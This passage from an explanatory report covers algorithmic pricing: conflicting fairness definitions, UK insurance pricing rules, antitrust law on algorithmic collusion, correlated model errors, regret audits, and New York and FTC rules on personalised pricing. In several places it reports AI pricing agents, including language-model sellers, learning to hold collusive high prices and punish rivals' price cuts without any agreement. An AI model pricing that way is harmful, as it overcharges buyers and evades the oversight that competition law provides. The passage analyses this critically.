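Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this problem levelling down, where a system becomes more equal by treating some people worse without helping anyone else. For example, a cancer-screening program could equalise its error rates by missing more cancers in the group it used to serve well. Collusion is a clear case. The learned tax in credit is harder to classify, because low-income borrowers gained, but it's unclear whether the other groups had to lose so much for that to happen.

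Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend minimum standards for every group rather than equal outcomes. A regulator could require, for example, that at least 70 percent of each income group be able to find a policy or loan they are willing to buy. Collusion would fail that test in both simulations because its average opt-out rates exceed 30 percent, so at least one group's rate must too.

A minimum standard can occasionally help the seller too. *Learning Fair Demand Models* gives an example in which a seller underestimates how sensitive one group is to price and charges that group about 2.16, when the most profitable price is 2.00. A price cap of 2.00 would raise the seller's profit from the group by 0.6 percent and the group's surplus by about 18 percent. The seller gains only because it misjudged demand. A seller that estimated demand correctly would lose profit under any cap that changed its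 price.

### Why definitions of buyer fairness conflict

Thibodeau and colleagues define fairness as equal access, but a regulator could also ask for equal prices or equal benefits. Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei, in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, proved that a seller generally can't provide all of these at once. They consider four definitions of equal treatment for two groups:

- both pay the same price
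- the same share of each group buys, which also means equal opt-out rates
- both get the same average surplus per person
- the people who don't buy value the product equally on average

The last definition is meant to catch cases where one group's non-buyers wanted the product much more than the other's.

The proof starts from what the average person in a group thinks the product is worth. For buyers, that value consists of the price they pay plus their surplus. Non-buyers simply keep their valuation. If $p$ is the price, $q$ the share who buy, $S$ the average surplus across the whole group and $N$ the average valuation among non-buyers, the group's average valuation is

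$$\bar{V} = pq + S + (1-q)N$$

The four quantities on the right determine each group's average valuation, so if the groups value the product differently on average, at least one of the four must differ between them.

A small example shows how sharply they can conflict. Suppose two groups of equal size value a product differently, with values spread evenly from 0 to 6 in group A and from 0 to 10 in group B. There is one seller, whose cost is 2 per unit. The table gives the seller's most profitable prices under each rule, with profit counted per pair of people, one from each group.

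| What the seller must equalise | Price for A and B | Share who buy in A and B | Surplus per person in A and B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.00, 6.00 | 33%, 40% | 0.33, 0.80 | 2.27 |
| Price | 4.75, 4.75 | 21%, 53% | 0.13, 1.38 | 2.02 |
| Share who buy | 3.75, 6.25 | 37.5%, 37.5% | 0.42, 0.70 | 2.25 |
| Surplus | 3.45, 6.71 | 42%, 33% | 0.54, 0.54 | 2.17 |

In this example, charging both groups the same price raises group A's price and widens the gap in access from 7 to 32 percentage points. Equal access requires group B to pay two-thirds more than group A, and equal surplus requires it to pay almost twice as much as group A. Only the first and last definitions on the list can hold at the same time here, because non-buyers' average valuation is always half the price.

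Cohen and colleagues also show that the fairness definition that protects the poorer group may not be best for buyers overall. With valuations like these, any move towards equal access lowers profit and total consumer surplus. A small move towards equal prices raises total surplus, although in the example the whole gain goes to group B. A larger move can exclude the poorer group. In one of their own examples, once the seller has to close more than about a fifth of the price gap, it charges everyone a price that nobody in that group will pay.

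Equal prices and equal access also conflict in the simulated insurance market. If the two insurers' products are equally attractive, the demand formula implies that in the free market the costlier insurer charges high-income buyers more than 6.50 and low-income buyers less than 5.93, even though low-income buyers cost more to cover. Low-income buyers still opt out more often because they are more sensitive to price. Requiring equal prices would probably raise what they pay and lead more of them to opt out. In the credit market, low-income borrowers pay at least 2.49 and high-income borrowers about 1, so making loans cheaper for low-income borrowers would help equalize both prices and access.

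Charging the same price to customers who cost different amounts to insure produces unequal markups. If one driver costs an insurer 300 a year and another costs 400, charging both 450 gives markups of 150 and 50. *Welfare implications of fair and accountable insurance pricing* (2026) reports this pattern in two French motor insurance datasets, where equalising prices between men and women removed the price gap but widened the gap in markups.

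Since January 2022, home and motor insurers in the UK have not been allowed to charge a renewing customer more than an equivalent new one. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) studied the effects for the Financial Conduct Authority, which made the rule, in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*. In motor insurance, new customers paid on average about £21 more than existing ones before the rule and about £109 more after it. The researchers considered the wider gap a sign of success, because renewing drivers are less risky and had been overcharged for their risk.

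### Fairness rules between competing sellers

The proof by Cohen and colleagues concerns a single seller. When a seller has rivals, a rule against unequal prices can also weaken competition. *Fairness Regulation of Prices in Competitive Markets* models two firms, each with loyal customers in a different market. Neither firm may let its prices in the two markets differ by more than a set amount. The rule can benefit both firms and buyers when competition is intense, but it can lead to high, collusive prices when competition is weak. Xingyu Fu, one of the researchers, explains in UNSW Business School's *How banning loyalty penalties can help* that undercutting a rival for its loyal customers may break the rule, so each firm leaves the other's customers alone.

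Suppose a firm has 100 loyal customers who each pay 10, and each costs 2 to serve. By offering 7 to its rival's customers, it could win 50 of them and earn an extra 250. If the rule made it offer 7 to its own customers as well, it would lose 300 from them, so the price cut would no longer be profitable.

The tax could discourage price cuts in a similar way. A lender that offers a lower rate to high-income borrowers attracts more of them, which may widen its gap and move it into a higher tax bracket. This might help explain why insurers earned more under the learned tax than in the free market, even after tax. Thibodeau and colleagues describe the policy as producing a kind of tacit cooperation between firms and recommend checking that such a tax is compatible with antitrust law.

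Chan and colleagues estimate that the British rule lowered motor insurance prices by an average of £6.63 per policy, after allowing for inflation and other influences. That would save drivers about £1.6 billion over ten years, although the estimate ranges from £163 million to £3.0 billion. The regulator had forecast £2.5 billion. In home insurance, the difference between what existing and new customers paid fell from about £95 to £49, but the evaluation found no statistically significant effect on overall prices.

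## What competition and pricing laws can reach

Britain's insurance rule controls one kind of price difference in one industry. Most sellers that use pricing agents are subject only to general competition and consumer law. As of December 2026, US and EU competition law prohibits sellers from agreeing on prices, with or without software. Several US states and cities also restrict prices based on a buyer's personal data. But sellers whose agents set high prices independently, or who earn more because their software is better, generally break no law.

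### Why parallel prices are not an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. A plaintiff must show that separate firms made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably. Price-fixing between competitors is illegal per se, so courts don't consider the firms' reasons or the effect on the market, as Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*. The main dispute in a price-fixing case is therefore usually whether the firms made an agreement.

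Parallel prices don't prove an agreement. If the wholesale price of petrol rises by 5 cents, two stations may both add 5 cents the next morning without contacting each other. Plaintiffs therefore look for "plus factors", facts that make independent action less likely, such as a firm acting against its own interest. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that even the opening complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible.

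Article 101 of the EU treaty is somewhat broader. It prohibits both agreements between firms and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation without a formal agreement. A concerted practice still requires some form of contact. In the *Wood Pulp* case (1993), the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them, because firms are allowed to adapt to what their rivals do.

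Contact between competitors can take place through software. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a booking system used by Lithuanian travel agencies sent them a message announcing a cap on online discounts. The court allowed judges to presume that agencies had colluded if they knew of the message and didn't object. In the United States, a poster seller pleaded guilty in 2015 to fixing prices on Amazon with rivals, who had agreed to use algorithms to set those prices.

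Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents had no such contact, so their high prices would probably be lawful under both systems. The same would apply to the German petrol stations whose margins rose, if each station adopted its software independently.

### Leaders, followers and better-equipped sellers

Lee worried that a liability rule might target the seller that raises prices first, even when the sellers that follow gain more. Existing law mostly avoids this problem. If sellers agreed on a price, a US court can order any one of them to pay for the whole overcharge, however they divided the gain. If they didn't agree, section 1 applies to neither the leader nor the followers. The problem would arise under a new rule that made sellers liable for high prices they hadn't agreed on.

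Earning more than a rival isn't an offence either. Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits monopolisation, which requires monopoly power and conduct that excludes competitors. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said charging monopoly prices is not in itself unlawful, since the prospect of high profits encourages firms to innovate. Article 102 of the EU treaty goes further and lists unfair selling prices as a possible abuse, but it applies only to dominant firms.

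These limits are reasonable because a law against lopsided profits would protect the rival seller at buyers' expense. The language model that took 71 percent of the profit when competing against older algorithms did so mostly by charging less. Competition law could already apply if a dominant seller used its software to price below cost until a rival closed.

### Software that competitors share

Competing sellers often buy the same pricing software, which makes it harder to tell whether they are acting independently. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a US federal appeals court held that Las Vegas hotels' licences for the same pricing software did not in themselves restrain trade. The US Justice Department sued RealPage over software that used competing landlords' private data to recommend rents. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using the landlords' current private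 data for this purpose.

The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, is aimed at shared pricing software in every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. Using or distributing one is illegal as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or when someone coerces another party into adopting the price the algorithm recommends.

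The first prohibition adds little, because conspiracies to fix prices were already illegal. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that the law may not extend the range of violations in practice. The second may matter more, but the law doesn't define coercion, and the law firm Morgan Lewis considers this a source of uncertainty in *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025). For example, a marketplace might risk liability if it hid sellers who ignored its suggested prices.

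An earlier draft went much further. It would have prohibited using a common algorithm if the user knew, or should have known, that someone else was using it for similar products, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Two shops that knowingly used the same tool could have been liable even if they had never communicated.

The final law makes cases easier to start. A complaint must still make a conspiracy plausible, but it need not include facts that tend to exclude independent action. This standard applies to every case under California's main antitrust statute, not only those about software. A companion law raised the maximum corporate criminal penalty to $6 million, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025).

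Lee's four Claude sellers might well count as users of a common pricing algorithm, since each gave its rivals' prices to the same model. But they would break neither prohibition without conspiracy or coercion. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* adds that the law doesn't affect businesses that use their own proprietary tools.

New York's stricter rule for housing prohibits landlords from setting rents based on software that performs a "coordinating function". On 29 September 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked that provision, describing the decision as a close call. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) explains that the court treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which the US Constitution partly protects.

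### How similar models weaken competition

Sellers can also weaken competition by choosing similar models, even if they share no vendor or data. Jo and colleagues studied a market where two firms each use a model to predict whether a buyer would pay the full price, and offer a discount to buyers they predict would not. Separate models make different mistakes, so a buyer who misses out on the discount at one firm may get it from the other. If the models make the same mistakes, that buyer faces the full price at both.

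The table applies the paper's payoffs to one of its settings. The full price is 3, the discounted price is 1 and the firms have no costs. Three-quarters of buyers would pay the full price if they had to, and the rest will pay only the discounted price. If the firms quote different prices to someone who would pay either, that buyer chooses the cheaper offer 90 percent of the time. Accuracy is the share of each group that a model classifies correctly, and profit is per potential buyer.

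| The firms' models | Accuracy | Profit per firm | Buyers willing to pay 3 who do so | Other buyers who get the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.60 | 0.79 | 41% | 84% |
| Separate | 0.70 | 0.89 | 53% | 91% |
| Identical | 0.60 | 0.90 | 60% | 60% |

The firms earn slightly more with identical models than with separate models that are clearly more accurate. Both groups of buyers are worse off with identical models, because more of those who can pay the full price do so and many more of the others go without.

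Jo and colleagues prove that, with everything else equal, buyers do worse as the models' errors become more correlated. Firms with equally accurate models prefer correlated errors if

$$\sigma < \frac{R\theta - 1}{2\theta(R-1)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the chance that a buyer who would pay either price takes the more expensive offer, $R$ is the full price divided by the discounted one, and $\theta$ is the share of buyers who would pay the full price. In the example, the limit is about 0.42 and $\sigma$ is only 0.10. Firms gain most from similar errors when buyers shop around, because a firm charging the full price then risks losing the most sales.

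The researchers also tested the idea on 2018 census records from California, with two simulated firms predicting who earned more than $50,000. The firms could use random forests, which were more accurate, or logistic regression, a simpler method whose errors were more alike across firms. When the gap between the two prices was fairly large and buyers were sensitive to price, each firm earned more if both used logistic regression. The researchers assumed, rather than measured, how buyers would respond to prices, so this doesn't show that real firms behave this way.

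Jo and colleagues argue that knowingly choosing a less accurate model to match a rival could be a plus factor. If both firms start with the more accurate model, the first to switch loses profit unless the other follows, so publicly announcing the switch might amount to an invitation to collude. Choosing the most accurate model available would usually be innocent, even if a rival used it too.

A firm's motive for choosing a simpler pricing model would be difficult to prove. Firms often prefer simpler models because they are cheaper to run or easier to explain to a regulator. Internal messages about why a firm chose its model would probably be better evidence than the choice itself.

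### Whether to judge algorithms by their results

Like several legal scholars, Jo and colleagues suggest that easier collusion through algorithms may justify revising antitrust standards. Buyers pay the same high price whether sellers agreed on it or their agents learned it. Agents that learn from posted prices leave no evidence of a deal, such as the messages human conspirators may leave behind. But investigators can test software in ways they can't test people. They could rerun an agent and check whether it punishes price cuts, as Calvano and colleagues did.

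The main objection to banning coordination that involves no agreement is that sellers can't easily obey the ban. In *Clamp-All v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988), Judge Stephen Breyer wrote that such pricing is undesirable but that courts can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. A shop owner who keeps prices up because the shop across the street would match any cut is making an ordinary business decision.

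Proposed audits have the same problem. Hartline, Long and Zhang, cited by Jo and colleagues, proposed in 2024 that regulators test pricing data for regret, the measure that no-regret learners keep low. In the two-seller logit market, a seller at the monopoly price earns 0.337 per period. It would earn 0.410 by cutting its price to 1.66 if its rival didn't react, so its regret is 0.073. At the competitive price, regret is zero. The audit would therefore detect the high prices in this market.

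An audit that measures regret could penalise sellers who are not colluding. In Brown and MacKay's example, the slower seller charges a high price only because it expects its faster rival to react to any cut. The audit would find regret of 0.14 for the slower seller and none for the faster one, although the faster one gains more from the high prices.

A test based on prices alone would have its own false positives. Lee's GPT sellers often priced above the monopoly level but earned too little to count as a successful cartel. The regulator would also need to know each seller's costs and demand to set a lawful maximum price.

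Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, an existing US law, offers a narrower approach. It prohibits unfair methods of competition, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't have to prove an agreement. In its 2023 complaint against Amazon, the FTC used Section 5 to challenge Project Nessie, an algorithm that allegedly raised prices where it predicted other shops would follow. A federal judge allowed the claim to proceed in 2024. Amazon disputes the FTC's account of the project.

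A rule about how sellers design and instruct their software would be easier to follow than a rule about the resulting prices. For example, it could prohibit sellers from building in punishments for price cuts. But it wouldn't cover agents that learned on their own to punish cuts, and it might also prohibit the simple undercutting strategy studied by Wang and colleagues, which punishes cuts only as a side effect.

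### Prices based on personal data

Neither section 1 nor Article 101 prevents a seller from independently charging two shoppers different prices. Some newer rules require sellers to disclose personalised prices, and others ban them. Since 2022, EU law has required online sellers to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalised a price. In the United States, such rules are being tested mainly in New York.

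| Rule | Status | What sellers must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | In force since 10 November 2025 | Display a notice with the price | $1,000 per violation |
| New York's One Fair Price Act | Passed in June 2026, unsigned in mid-November | Stop using personal data to set individual prices | $5,000, then $20,000 for each later violation, or the profit if higher |
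| New York City's ban | Passed by the council on 12 November 2026 | Stop using personal data to set individual prices | $1,000 per violation |
| FTC's proposed policy | Published for comment on 19 August 2026 | Disclose the practice, its basis and the types of data used | None of its own |

The notice required by the disclosure act reads "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. It doesn't show whether buyers are paying more or less than others, so both buyers in the earlier example with separate prices of 3 and 1.40 would see the same notice. Before enforcing the law, the state's attorney general must warn the business and give it time to comply, according to Kelley Drye's *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect*.

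The One Fair Price Act would replace that notice with a ban. The governor has until 31 December 2026 to act on it. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that Seattle, Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey already have bans. Maryland's covers only food retailers and delivery services.

A ban protects buyers who would otherwise pay more, but it can hurt those who would pay less, such as the buyer who paid 1.40 in that example. New York's state and city bills reduce this risk by allowing genuine discounts, including loyalty programmes and lower prices for groups such as veterans. But a seller can post a high price and give most buyers a discount, which has much the same effect as charging a few buyers more, so the bans' effect will depend heavily on which discounts count as genuine.

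The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) acknowledges that the agency cannot ban personalized pricing outright. It warns that undisclosed personalized pricing is likely to be unfair or deceptive where buyers expect everyone to see the same price. Its examples include a grocery chain charging more for milk because several children live in the home, and a ride-hailing company charging more because the user has no competing app installed. The FTC takes no position on whether such prices can be unfair when sellers fully disclose them. It also accepts that insurance and credit prices must vary with a customer's risk, so the statement doesn't require the equal access that Thibodeau and colleagues' simulated tax was meant to encourage.

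Businesses are challenging these laws on free-speech grounds. A federal judge dismissed the National Retail Federation's case against New York's disclosure act in October 2025, as Stempel reported for Reuters, and the federation appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation, in *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026), argues that New York has not shown that the prices the act covers harm the public. Devlin considers laws that restrict pricing recommendations, such as the One Fair Price Act, to be the most vulnerable to challenge after the RealPage ruling. Disclosure laws may therefore be easier to defend than bans, though they do less for buyers.

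It is still unclear how common personal pricing is, and many companies deny using it. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) describes an investigation in which Target's app priced the same television at $499 or $599 depending on whether the shopper was inside the store or in its car park. In October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. The FTC's policy statement cites research showing that buyers can be worse off when only some sellers can personalise prices than when all or none can.
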